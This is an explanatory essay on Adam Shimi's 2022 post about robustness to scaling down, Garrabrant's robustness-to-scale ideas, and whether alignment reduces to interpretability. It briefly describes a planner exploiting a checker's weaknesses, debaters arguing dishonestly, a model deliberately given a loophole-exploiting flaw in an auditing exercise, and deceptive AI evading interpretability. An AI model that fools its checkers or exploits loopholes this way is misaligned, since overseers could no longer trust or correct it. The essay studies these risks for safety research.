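# Adam Shimi's 2022 change of mind on robustness to scaling down

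## Garrabrant's three kinds of robustness to scale, and Shimi's first view of them

Adam Shimi is a researcher in AI alignment, the attempt to get AI systems to do what people want, without harmful aims of their own. In 2022 Shimi worked at Conjecture, a for-profit alignment startup in London. On 23 July that year, Shimi published a short post, *Robustness to Scaling Down*, retracting an earlier low opinion of one of Scott Garrabrant's ideas. The post uses that idea to criticize arguments that solving one research problem perfectly would solve alignment as a whole.

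Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded the company. When Conjecture (2022) announced itself that April, its plans included experiments on large language models, some of them in interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model). It also planned conceptual research, meaning work on what the alignment problem is and what a solution would need. Shimi, until then an independent researcher, was to manage a programme for outside conceptual researchers and an incubator for new ones.

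### Three ways to depend on capability

Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment. On 21 February 2018, Garrabrant published *Robustness to Scale*, a very short post, on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish. Garrabrant wrote that a proposal for an AI should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the AI's capabilities change, and distinguished three ways a proposal can fall short.

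A proposal is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the AI being too weak to do harm. To check this, Garrabrant suggests imagining what would happen if the AI really did maximise whatever it optimises for. In one of the post's examples, the designers expect the AI to carry out a task in a particular way, but a smarter version finds a disastrous way they had not thought of. In another, the designers add restrictions so that the AI's best way of reaching its goal has a side effect they like, but a smarter version gets around the restrictions and no longer produces the side effect.

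Relative scale concerns the parts of a single system. Suppose one component suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. While the two are about equally capable, the checker has a fair chance of catching bad plans. If the suggester pulls ahead, it may find plans that pass because they exploit the checker's weaknesses. In the comments under *Robustness to Scale*, one reader thought it might be enough to make the mild assumption that a single training update does not make a model much better. Someone pointed out in reply that when the two sides of a game have different tasks, training can improve play on one side faster than on the other, so small updates don't guarantee that the sides stay evenly matched. The first reader agreed that such games were the interesting cases.

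The remaining kind is robustness to scaling down, which a proposal has if it does not depend on the AI being sufficiently powerful. Garrabrant immediately weakens this requirement, because a system can't really keep working without the abilities it relies on, though a designer can perhaps make sure that it fails gracefully. His example is an AI that predicts people and uses the predictions to decide what to do. If the predictions are perfect, the AI takes only actions that the predicted people would approve of, but with worse predictions it gets some people wrong. If the design stacks many predicted people together, the errors may multiply until the system optimises for what looks like a random goal.

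A rough calculation, using illustrative figures that are not Garrabrant's, shows how little error this takes. Suppose that a decision rests on *n* predictions, that each is right with probability *p*, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all of them are right is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 99%, that chance falls to about half after 69 predictions and about 37% after 100. If *p* is 99.9%, it is about 90% after 100. For a 99% chance of getting all 100 right, the AI can be wrong only about once in ten thousand predictions.

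Real errors would probably not be independent. If they all came from one misunderstanding about people, they would cluster, so more runs would have no errors and the rest would have errors throughout. Wrong predictions also don't always do harm, since people may approve of an action for reasons the AI got wrong. But an AI that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval will tend to choose actions whose approval it has overestimated, so its average accuracy will overstate how accurate it is about the actions it chooses.

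One commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested treating a dog as a scaled-down human. A guard dog may bite an intruder whom a person would recognise as a police officer from the uniform. Owners respond by training the dog about police, or by keeping it on a leash until a human approves of what it is about to do. The commenter proposed that a human or a more powerful AI could similarly verify each of a weak AI's actions beforehand. This is an example of what "failing gracefully" could mean, but it makes safety depend on how the checker compares with the AI it checks, which raises the problem of relative scale again.

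It also matters what the AI is trying to predict. The best-known version of the target "what people would approve of on reflection" is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, coined the term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An AI aimed at CEV has to predict judgements that nobody has made yet, so its designers can't check its predictions against people's actual answers. They could do so if the AI only had to predict what people approve of today.

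Garrabrant worried about robustness to scale because AI progress might be fast. The post describes AI as very early on a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Large differences in capability could therefore arrive quickly, and Garrabrant expected that scaled-up and partially scaled-up versions of the proposals of the time would exist. The partial versions matter for scaling down because a design that is safe only near the top of the curve would be unsafe on the way there.

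Garrabrant said his post was meant to communicate, not to persuade. He accepted that developers might choose to build an artificial general intelligence that is not robust to scale, as long as they realised they were doing it. He ends by conceding that robustness to scale is hard to achieve, so people may end up relying on fragile systems, and should then take care to keep them within safe bounds. One commenter still feared that somebody with a bright but flawed idea would read the post and scrap something that more experienced people could have repaired. Another, with a background in complex systems, doubted that even a design that looks robust should reassure anyone much, since properties that seem not to change with scale usually hold across only some orders of magnitude.

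### Reception

LessWrong's curators selected the post soon after it appeared. In April 2018 Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran a prize for alignment research, awarded Garrabrant $4,000 for a group of posts. Their announcement links to *Robustness to Scale*, so it was very probably one of the group. Two years later the site's users voted on the best writing of 2018. According to *2018 Review*, the post tied for last place in the top 15, out of 75 posts, and came sixth among the 20 about AI. Only 59 people voted, and the organisers thought the ranking was accurate to within about ten places, so the exact position means little, but the result suggests that a small and interested group thought well of the post.

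The reviewers who explained their votes mostly valued the vocabulary. One used the terms "all the time". Another considered robustness to scale one of the main explanations for why MIRI's style of research is useful and why alignment work should start early, but had known the concept before the post and wasn't sure that anyone had learned it there. A third habitually tested proposals by asking how a design would stand up to scaling *up*. Scaling down got less attention. One reader, who was not an AI researcher, had never thought about scaling down or relative scale before. Another person replied that machine learning researchers think about those two more often than about scaling up, because they arise more often in present systems and are harder to fix.

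The commenter who had defended the mild assumption about training updates said they were less interested in scaling down. They saw no strong reason for concern if experiments can verify that a component is well above the level of capability at which the whole system would fail. That is a good answer for many components. For example, an engineer who needs a speech recogniser to get 95% of words right can measure whether it does.

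But this answer works only if the engineer knows where the failure level is and has a test that resembles real use. In the illustration above, the level was about one error in ten thousand predictions. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI does better than that would take roughly 30,000 test predictions without a mistake, drawn from the kinds of situation the AI will later face. Such a test would be expensive but perhaps feasible for predictions of what people approve of now, whereas for CEV there is no answer key to check the predictions against. So the objection removes the concern about scaling down where the ability can be measured, but not in the ambitious case, which is the one conceptual researchers tended to discuss.

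### Solutions that work in the limit

Shimi writes in *Robustness to Scaling Down* that scaling up had always seemed obviously important, and that relative scale made sense, though it was less intuitive. Scaling down, however, at first felt like a criticism of people who had solutions that worked "in the limit", with an AI of perfect or unbounded ability. No one had anything close to such a solution, so the criticism seemed to apply to no one.

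An older comment by Shimi, left under *Robustness to Scale* in about 2021, is consistent with this. Shimi had been rereading the post while thinking about the approximations researchers make in alignment, and described robustness to scaling down as the question of whether a proposal works only in the limit of optimality. Shimi had evidently understood that the idea was a check on idealised solutions, but had not found a use for it.

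John Wentworth (2020) gave the standard reason for working on idealised solutions in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, without claiming it was new. People planning something concentrate on the hard parts. A driver going from New York to Los Angeles thinks about roads and ignores petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but in an electric car the charging stations would shape the whole route. In AI, computing power and data are both growing quickly, so Wentworth counts any problem that more of them would solve as easy, and the hard problems as those that would remain with an unlimited supply.

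Wentworth then treats predictive power as readily available too, because researchers basically know how to get the best possible predictions from unlimited data and computation. They could start from a low-level model of physics and update it on the evidence by the rules of probability. They could also approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Nobody expects to build an AI like that, but imagining one helps identify the problems that would remain, which are likely to be hard parts of alignment.

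In the comments, Wentworth described the strategy as problem relaxation, which means removing a constraint, solving the easier problem, and using that solution as a guide to the original one. Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed version, so the relaxed version can't be harder. A problem that researchers don't know how to solve even with infinite computing power is a good candidate for a hard one. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, argued that good finite algorithms often tend towards some neat infinite one, which is often easier to find and so is a sensible place to start looking for approximations.

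John Maxwell replied to Wentworth with a link to Garrabrant's post. Maxwell noted that some failures don't appear with existing algorithms and might appear only in the limit, and that it was unclear how much to worry about those. Wentworth agreed that trouble with one particular infinite algorithm does not show that the underlying problem is hard, since a designer can use a different algorithm.

Maxwell worried about scaling up, but scaling down is at least as serious a worry for this method. Although failure on the relaxed problem implies trouble with the real one, success implies very little, since the solution may depend on exactly the resources the researcher assumed would be available. A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* had made nearly this point about Garrabrant's idea, noting that one might know how to solve alignment given a computer that runs any halting program arbitrarily fast,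 and then find that the solution breaks without that assumption. In Garrabrant's own example, the AI that acts on predicted approval fails when its predictions are inaccurate, and predictive power is one of the things Wentworth assumes is plentiful.

Given that way of working, Shimi's first view was reasonable. Scaling down tests whether a solution that works in the limit also works on real machines, and researchers who have not yet solved the problem in the limit have no solution to test. But his view rested on a narrow reading of Garrabrant, who wrote of a system that depends on being "sufficiently powerful". A system can be sufficiently powerful and still be far from perfect. A design that is safe when its predictions are 99.9% accurate and dangerous when they are 99% accurate does not need an ideal AI, and it still fails when scaled down. On this broader reading, researchers could already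 have applied the test to plenty of designs in 2018. In 2022 Shimi found a different use for the test, applying it to arguments that solving some problem perfectly would be enough for alignment. People were making such arguments whether or not they had a solution.

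## Robustness to scaling down as a test of reductions

In computer science, a reduction uses a solution to one problem to solve another. Shimi gave an example from running in an earlier essay. Anyone who can run a marathon can also run five kilometres, so if five kilometres were impossible, a marathon would be too. Alignment researchers use reductions more loosely when they argue that solving some problem X would be enough to solve alignment. Shimi changed his mind because he saw that Garrabrant's idea applies to these arguments. One can test each argument by asking whether it still holds if researchers solve X only partly.

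### From a weaker AI to a partial solution

*Robustness to Scale* gives the example of an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts on it. Shimi retells this a little loosely, as a plan for the AI to find out what people value and then pursue it. On this reading, inaccurate predictions are a problem for anyone who thinks alignment reduces to pointing an AI at human values, because the AI may have to be pointed at them almost exactly.

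In that example the AI itself runs the alignment scheme, the method meant to make it aligned. A less capable AI predicts people less well, so weakening the AI also weakens the scheme. Shimi thinks this is why Garrabrant wrote about the AI's capabilities. Shimi found it more useful to imagine weakening the scheme directly, because the test then also covers schemes that people or other tools carry out.

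Weakening the AI can have the opposite effect from weakening another part of the scheme. Suppose, in an example that is not from the post, that human inspectors review every plan an AI makes before it acts. If the AI becomes weaker, its plans probably become easier to check, and the scheme works better. But the scheme works worse if the inspectors become worse at their job, however capable the AI is.

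Despite its title, the post is about whether an alignment method tolerates mistakes, not whether it works on small or weak models. A method could work on models of every size and still depend on somebody carrying it out flawlessly, while another could need a very capable AI but work despite many mistakes.

### The argument and its limits

Shimi gives part of the general argument in the post and part in a reply to a commenter. Put together, it goes like this:

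1. Solving X perfectly would be enough to solve alignment.
2. The argument for this relies on the solution being perfect, or nearly so.
3. Researchers have no good reason to expect a perfect solution to X with high probability.
4. So the argument does not justify dropping work on everything else.

Critics of a reduction usually argue that X would not be enough, is impossible, or will take too long. Shimi grants that perfect X would be enough, and his argument requires only a modest doubt that researchers will achieve it.

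An argument that perfect X is enough doesn't establish whether partial X is enough. Partial X might still be enough for some other reason, or in combination with other work. Showing that partial X fails requires a separate argument about what goes wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 10% chance of solving X perfectly. The reduction then guarantees at least a 10% chance of solving alignment, and the rest depends on how often a partial solution is enough in the other 90% of cases. If it is enough four times in five, the total chance is 82%. If it is enough one time in fifty, the total is about 12%. The reduction is equally correct in both cases, so someone deciding how to spend a research budget can't learn from it which case they are in.

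The conclusion that other work should continue needs slightly more support than Shimi spells out, because other work takes people and money away from X. If concentrating on X would raise the chance of a perfect solution from 10% to 40%, and the alternatives had little to offer, it would make sense to concentrate on X even though the reduction fails the test.

Four days after the post on scaling down, Shimi published a longer one on when scientists should pursue several lines of research at once, *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?* It asks what the ideal strategy would be, leaving aside whether a field has enough resources. Shimi argues that several approaches to one problem are useful when there is more than one place to look for evidence. Physicists made a lot of progress in Newtonian mechanics with a single approach.

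Shimi's contrasting example is electrolysis. Early nineteenth-century chemists thought that an electric current split water into hydrogen and oxygen, but couldn't explain why the two gases appeared inches apart. They kept several imperfect theories alive for decades. The historian Hasok Chang, whom Shimi quotes, argues that this was wise, because Svante Arrhenius's later theory of ions drew on three rival systems. Chemistry had several approaches to pursue, but the test can't settle whether alignment does too. It removes one reason for relying entirely on X, but the case for any particular alternative depends on that alternative's own prospects.

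### Whether the test proves too much

Any approach fails if people do it badly enough, so a test that rejected approaches for that reason would reject all of them. Engineers nearly always finish the bridges they start, so the uselessness of half a bridge is a poor objection to building one. The test counts against an approach only when the argument for it depends on a level of success that researchers probably won't reach. Applying the test requires estimating how far short they are likely to fall and how much the result would suffer.

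Graph theory offers a simple example, though Shimi doesn't use it. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines called edges between some pairs of them. A *vertex cover* is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. An *independent set* is a set of vertices with no edges between them. The vertices outside a vertex cover always form an independent set, because an edge between two of them would have neither end in the cover. The smallest vertex cover leaves the largest independent set. This is an exactly correct reduction, since anyone who can find the smallest cover can also find the largest independent set.

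In a graph made of ten separate *cliques* of 100 vertices each, every vertex has an edge to every other vertex in its clique. A cover can leave out only one vertex from each clique, because an edge between two omitted vertices would have neither end in the cover. The smallest cover therefore has 990 vertices, and the 10 left over form a largest independent set. A cover of all 1,000 vertices is only 1% too big, but it leaves no vertices for an independent set. A cover of 995 is half a percent too big and leaves an independent set of at most 5 vertices, half the largest possible size.

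This is an easy mistake to make. One standard quick method repeatedly picks an edge that the cover does not yet touch and adds both its ends to the cover. The resulting cover is never more than twice the smallest possible size, but on this graph it always contains all 1,000 vertices.

The reduction is very fragile on some graphs and quite sturdy on others. If the smallest cover has *c* vertices and the largest independent set has *s*, a cover that is too big by a fraction *e* gives an independent set that is too small by a fraction *e* × *c*/*s*. In the ten cliques, *c*/*s* is 99, so the reduction multiplies the error by 99. In a graph made of 500 edges that share no vertices, *c* and *s* are both 500, so a cover that is 1% too big gives an independent set that is 1% too small.

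Other reductions are robust to scaling down on every graph. The *complement* of a graph has the same vertices, with edges exactly where the original has none. A clique in the original is an independent set of the same size in the complement, so someone looking for a large clique can look for a large independent set in the complement. If they find one that is half the maximum size, they have a clique that is half the maximum size. Computer scientists call a reduction approximation-preserving if it turns approximate solutions to one problem into approximate solutions to the other, with some guarantee of quality.

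Shimi's test is whether a reduction of alignment has this property. Researchers can rarely calculate whether it does, because they have no scale on which a solution to X is 1% short of perfect. But the graphs do show that the test doesn't reject every reduction, and that a partial solution can look very good as a solution to X and still be worthless for solving the original problem.

### Flawed solutions and weaker ones

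The first commenter under Shimi's post raised a similar worry. Shimi had defined robustness to scaling down in terms of an imperfect AI, but then discussed imperfect interpretability, which is a flaw in the approach. The commenter could imagine techniques that work despite a flawed AI, but found it hard to see how any approach could work despite its own flaws, and asked for an example.

Shimi agreed that this was a real difference from Garrabrant's definition, and said the new version generalised one interesting part of the old one. He then distinguished flawed solutions, which trivially don't work, from solutions that merely fall short of the strongest version. He claimed that the reductions need a particularly ambitious version of X, that nobody was then working on that version, and that there was no reason to be confident enough of reaching it to neglect everything else. His example of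 a solution that might work combined incomplete interpretability with conceptual work on what dangerous behaviour looks like. The commenter was satisfied with this reply.

The distinction is useful because researchers can add other work to a partial solution whose limits they know. A road map that shows only the main roads is weaker than a full map, but a driver who knows this can plan around it, perhaps by asking for directions at the end. A map with roads in the wrong places is flawed, and it will mislead the driver without warning. If researchers mistake a partial solution for a complete one, they will rely on it where it doesn't apply, and it will do the same damage as a flawed one.

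Shimi later added several paragraphs to the post, noting that the comments had shown he hadn't been clear enough. The additions explain how the AI and the alignment scheme coincide in Garrabrant's example, and why it helps to separate them. The copy on Conjecture's website includes these paragraphs.

### The omnipotence test and a harsher one

Another commenter paired Shimi's idea with a test for scaling up. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows everything and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do harm, they should treat that as a bug, even if they never expect it to become so powerful. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA discovering that a bug in a rocket's program would make the engines explode during a rare alignment of four planets. The engineers would fix the bug without asking when the next alignment was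 due.

One plan Yudkowsky criticizes has programmers watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button. This assumes that no gain comes too fast for people to react. He would prefer an AI that detects such gains itself and pauses until the programmers approve. He also wants designers to then assume that this safeguard has failed and add barriers, such as shielding that stops the computer from sending radio signals. This second step is already close to asking what happens if the main solution is incomplete.

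The commenter argued that any maximiser with a stable goal will fail the omnipotence test unless its target is exactly CEV, because of Goodhart's law. Under this law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises hard for it. Shimi had once illustrated the law with a person who puts on running shoes only to go running. Putting on the shoes is a good measure of running until the person tries to maximise it and spends the day taking the shoes off and putting them on again.

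If the commenter is right, building a maximizer and pointing it at human values leaves about as little room for a partial solution as any plan could. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion doubted that values are so fragile that any gap between a description and what is truly good would lose everything, and thought the claim rested on a few examples. The commenter's claim is more plausible for an omnipotent maximizer than for an AI that has limited power or doesn't maximize. The commenter also mentioned a newer approach, designing AIs that can act very well without maximizing anything. In terms of Shimi's test, this replaces a plan that needs a perfect target with one that may not need it.

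This commenter took scaling down to mean making some parts of a system ineffective, even implausibly so, and asking whether the other parts would take advantage. The commenter counted civilisation as one of these parts because it holds the values the AI is supposed to serve. This reading is closer to Garrabrant's worry about the relative strength of components than to Shimi's question about arguments. The commenter then suggested a harsher test, in which a capable adversary has taken over one part and is using it to undermine the rest.

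In a separate LessWrong discussion, someone objected that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a massive mistake somewhere else. Another person replied that no malice is necessary. An AI that plans will tend to find bad actions that its value function (the part that rates outcomes) has overrated, like the AI that picks actions whose approval it has overestimated.

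Repeated attempts make failure more likely. If a checker catches 99% of bad plans and its errors are independent, a planner that proposes 500 bad plans has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one through. A partial solution that looks nearly perfect in ordinary cases can therefore be almost useless against a search, so there is good reason to ask what a solution will face before deciding how much imperfection is acceptable.

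### Vigilance about assumptions

Shimi calls the test a basic tool of *epistemological vigilance*, the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind an argument or method. He took the phrase from the French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, who borrowed it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. A researcher lacks this vigilance if, for example, they ask children to sort their games into three ready-made categories and then take the result as proof that the categories are real.

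In June 2022, a month before the post on scaling down, Shimi published *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which lists six assumptions that work well in most of science and engineering but may fail in alignment. They are that the problem has known bounds, that researchers can experiment on the thing itself, that they can safely try again after a failure, that the future will resemble an average of present possibilities, that they can study the system in isolation, and that it will respond straightforwardly to interventions.

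The assumption that X is perfect is not on this list, but it resembles the assumption about bounds. Shimi warns against assuming a limit on an AI's power only because the limit makes a proof possible, and adds that "this is not an argument, just a wish". Researchers may assume such a limit if they have reason to believe in it or a way to enforce it. By the same standard, someone who defends a reduction can meet Shimi's test by showing that perfect X is likely or that partial X is enough.

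How much the test matters depends heavily on whether researchers can try again after a failure. Shimi describes how parts of the Apollo spacecraft broke constantly in testing, and engineers improved them until they stopped breaking. If alignment worked like that, a reduction that needed nearly perfect X would be less of a worry, because researchers could start with a partial solution and learn from its failures. But Shimi expected that a single failure with a powerful enough AI could be catastrophic.

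Shimi does not seem to have developed the test further. His later blog, *For Methods*, is about why problem-solving methods in any field succeed or fail. One of its posts, *A Methodologist's Apology*, cites alignment as a field that "has made next to no progress in ten years", but does not mention scaling down.

It does retell a story from the programmer Jimmy Koppel that fits the idea well. In the eighteenth century the Royal Navy learned to prevent scurvy with lemon juice. Nobody knew that the vitamin C prevented it, so in the nineteenth century people switched to limes, and sailors on polar voyages fell ill again. The navy had a working solution but couldn't tell which changes to it would do harm. A researcher with a partial solution to X is in a similar position unless they understand which features of the full solution the reduction relies on.

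### Guarantees that hold in the limit

Theorists who study idealised versions of current methods face a more technical form of the same question. A 2025 LessWrong post argued that safety methods should improve with more computing power, that theory should establish whether they would be safe in the limit, and that experiments should check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions.

One of the post's examples is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to make honest answers more likely. Theorists can treat a debate as a game and look for its equilibria, the states in which no player would gain by changing strategy. If honesty wins at equilibrium, the guarantee applies to perfectly trained debaters. The post's question about debate is whether training really reaches the equilibrium. Its question about another method is how the quality of an approximation improves with more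 computation.

A comment under the post describes experiments in which researchers trained a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model that stands in for human judgement. The score kept rising, but the true quality of the answers eventually fell. The two diverged less with a larger reward model, so a better approximation gave a better result, and the experiments showed roughly how much better. For debate, a proof about the equilibrium doesn't show how often a dishonest debater would win if training stopped a little short of it.

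## The claim that alignment reduces to interpretability

Shimi's first example of a reduction that fails the test is the claim that interpretability would be enough for alignment. If researchers could fully understand any AI model, they would see everything it thinks and is going to do, so they could catch every problem before it caused harm. They could even build a supervisor program to look for problems constantly and automatically. In a footnote, Shimi counts the ability to search a model efficiently for problems as part of "interpretability", since a complete description would be of little use if nobody could find anything in it.

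The argument is less detailed about what happens after someone finds a problem. In one LessWrong discussion, a sceptic pointed out that if an audit shows a model to be safe, the model would have been safe without the audit. If the audit shows that it is dangerous, the developer can shelve it, but someone else may build another. The sceptic conceded that clear evidence of danger might persuade others to wait, which would give alignment researchers more time. So even perfect interpretability might detect misalignment without fixing it.

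Shimi set such doubts aside. He objected that the reduction needs complete or almost complete interpretability, because tools that are "merely good or great" may miss something relevant to alignment. The objection doesn't make interpretability research less valuable, and Shimi thought researchers should definitely aim for full understanding. Partial tools might still be enough if, as he had described to the first commenter, they were combined with a mathematical account of behaviours such as deception, so that researchers knew what to look for.

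### Who came close to holding it

Shimi attributes the claim to "some researchers" without naming any, and the published views that come closest are all more cautious. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes the views of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah believed that with enough effort people could translate a neural network into readable code that was faithful to the network, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. If developers then found that a model had learned the wrong thing, they would have a "mulligan", a free second shot in golf, because they could throw the model away and train another.

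To measure progress, Olah's team used an *auditing game*, in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both cats and dogs as rifles. A second researcher has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah expected very strong interpretability to be possible, but in his account Hubinger describes it as a major help with safety and doesn't say it would be enough.

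Hubinger's own position was stronger. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), published about a month before Shimi's post, he wrote that he could feel good about humanity's chances only in worlds with powerful interpretability tools. He considered them the least replaceable requirement for success, but he also listed others, including a clear idea of what kind of model to aim for and AI companies willing to use the tools.

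Hubinger also distinguished best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means understanding some chosen part of a model, such as what one component does. Worst-case transparency means being able to tell whether a given property exists anywhere in the model. Most existing work was best-case, but alignment mainly needs worst-case transparency, because finding that one part is safe doesn't show that the others are. This is very close to Shimi's objection. But Hubinger expected progress to be gradual, and thought best-case tools could speed up other alignment research well before anyone had worst-case ones.

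Another LessWrong analysis, from May 2022, considered seven best-case scenarios for interpretability, beginning with full understanding of any network. It concluded that interpretability could help solve alignment but always had to be paired with some other proposal. It also raised the danger of falling short before Shimi did, giving the example of a lie detector for AI that was 99% accurate, which would be impressive, though the remaining 1% might be too great a risk.

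In August 2022, the month after Shimi's post, John Wentworth made the most explicit claim of a reduction. Alignment researchers often divide the problem into *outer alignment* (choosing the right goal for an AI) and *inner alignment* (making sure the trained AI pursues it). In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed finding the part of a model that searches for ways to reach a goal, finding the model's internal concept of what people want, and rewiring the search to aim at that concept. Wentworth called this "a true reduction of the problem", but only of inner alignment. The proposal also assumed that advanced models contain such a search process and that their concepts correspond to human ones.

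In the first comment, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah applied a test much like Shimi's. He preferred more complicated schemes partly because they "degrade gracefully with worse interpretability tools". In a debate between two AIs, for example, a debater that can show only that certain neurons are active in its opponent can still use this as evidence that the opponent is planning something dangerous. Wentworth's method can't use such weak tools, because engineers can't rewire a search they haven't located. Wentworth agreed that the choice between the approaches depended partly on this.

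The claim Shimi criticized was simpler than anything these researchers published. His objection applies to Wentworth's plan, which needs precise tools, but it is much weaker against Hubinger, who argued only that interpretability was necessary, not that it was sufficient.

### What would count as complete

How fully a network has been explained depends on the measure used. *Dmitry's Koan*, a LessWrong post on precision in interpretability, argues that researchers only ever interpret a network at some chosen level of precision. Its example is an 80-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model. Simple statistics about runs of three or four words account for almost all of the improvement in prediction between an untrained network and Llama, yet nobody would say that they explain Llama. At the other extreme, explaining everything would mean explaining the random noise left over from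 training.

The post suggests that a sensible interpretation can ignore circuits (small mechanisms inside the network) that only memorise one or two training examples, since they contribute little to overall performance. But a dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare situations may also have almost no effect on average performance. An explanation could therefore score 99.9% on a measure based on the average and still omit the behaviour a safety auditor needed to find.

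Shimi's own standard, capturing everything relevant to alignment, avoids this difficulty, but people can apply it only if they know what is relevant. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* proposes a modest version that makes this requirement explicit. Developers would list bad behaviours, hopefully all of them, and build a detector for each. They would ignore the "supervillainy" detector if it went off while a model was writing a superhero comic, but if it went off while the model was planning a disarmament conference, they would discard the text and start again. False alarms would be tolerable, but the detectors would have to catch almost every real case.

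This plan requires a nearly complete list and nearly complete detection of everything on it, so it still fails Shimi's test, even though nobody has to understand the whole model. Writing the list is also largely conceptual work, which supports his view that such work should continue alongside interpretability.

### Partial understanding and partial guarantees

The most precise evidence on the value of incomplete understanding comes from *compact proofs*. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

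The researchers first worked out how the networks did it. A network attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and then copies the number it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to construct computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes that the unexplained part lowers accuracy as much as possible. A good explanation should therefore allow a proof that is quick to check and still guarantees high accuracy.

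They tried 102 proof strategies. The results below are averages over the 151 networks, with the amount of calculation rounded to a power of two.

| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treats the network as three separate pathways | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Uses most of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
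| Also simplifies one minor pathway, using only a standard approximation | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Partial understanding clearly did give partial guarantees. The 95.3% proof took about four million times less calculation than running every input. Gross explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that with no understanding at all, the guarantee grows only in proportion to the inputs checked, so testing half of them guarantees at most 50%. More accurate explanations also tended to give better guarantees. Many of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, and networks that came closer to meeting this assumption tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length.

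But these guarantees concern average accuracy, so they are much weaker evidence than they seem that nothing dangerous is present. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, though it actually fails on about 13,000. If even one harmful response mattered, the proof could not rule it out. Gross told AXRP that the same method can be used to try to show that no bad input exists, but that the guarantee might then be much worse.

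The guarantee can also fail suddenly. The network's attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices (grids of numbers), and a simple approximation of the final product is very accurate. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. An explanation can be nearly right about every part and still provide no useful guarantee about the whole, just as a nearly perfect vertex cover can leave no independent set.

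The collapse happens in the proof, and the network still picks the right number 99.92% of the time. Assuming the worst about everything unexplained is a harsh standard, and Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might assume the typical case instead. That would give up the certainty the reduction is meant to provide, but it might be enough for many practical decisions.

It is also unclear how far the method will scale. Checking every input takes about a minute for inputs of four numbers, but Gross estimated that for twenty it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4, so understanding becomes more valuable as models grow. Gross had met no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, though he said they were very hard to get. The project had shifted towards using proofs to grade explanations, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends because proofs reward both accuracy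 and simplicity.

### From full understanding to useful tools

Understanding whole models was still a goal in April 2025, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features, or internal concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the company had found perhaps 3% of them at most.

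Anthropic's goal for 2027 was that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems", which is much less than the reduction requires. Amodei expected to use interpretability scans alongside other alignment methods, as a doctor uses an MRI before and after prescribing a drug. He wrote that interpretability was "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to find problems, and Shimi's objection is compatible with that view.

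Anthropic had recently tested this in an exercise resembling Olah's auditing game. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that incomplete tools can help find a real flaw in a language model. But the teams knew the model had a flaw, and finding a flaw that is known to exist is much easier than establishing that a model has none.

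In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued against his earlier view that researchers should rely on interpretability tools for high reliability. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms a network has learned.) He suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubted that human researchers could reach this with any known method, whether it looked inside models or only at their behaviour.

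Several of Nanda's reasons concern completeness. Interpretability tools make errors and explain only part of what a model does, and researchers have no independent record of what happens inside the model to check them against. Models also seem to have a long tail of odd, half-learned patterns alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guessed that deception would be among the cleaner mechanisms but wasn't sure, and he thought proving its absence would be extremely hard.

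He still wanted interpretability in a portfolio of safeguards, because it may fail in different cases from behavioural tests. A partial tool's value depends on which cases it misses as well as how many. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and interpretability checks miss 20%. If the failures are independent, only 2% of dangerous models get past both, but if the interpretability checks miss every model that the behavioural tests miss, 10% do.

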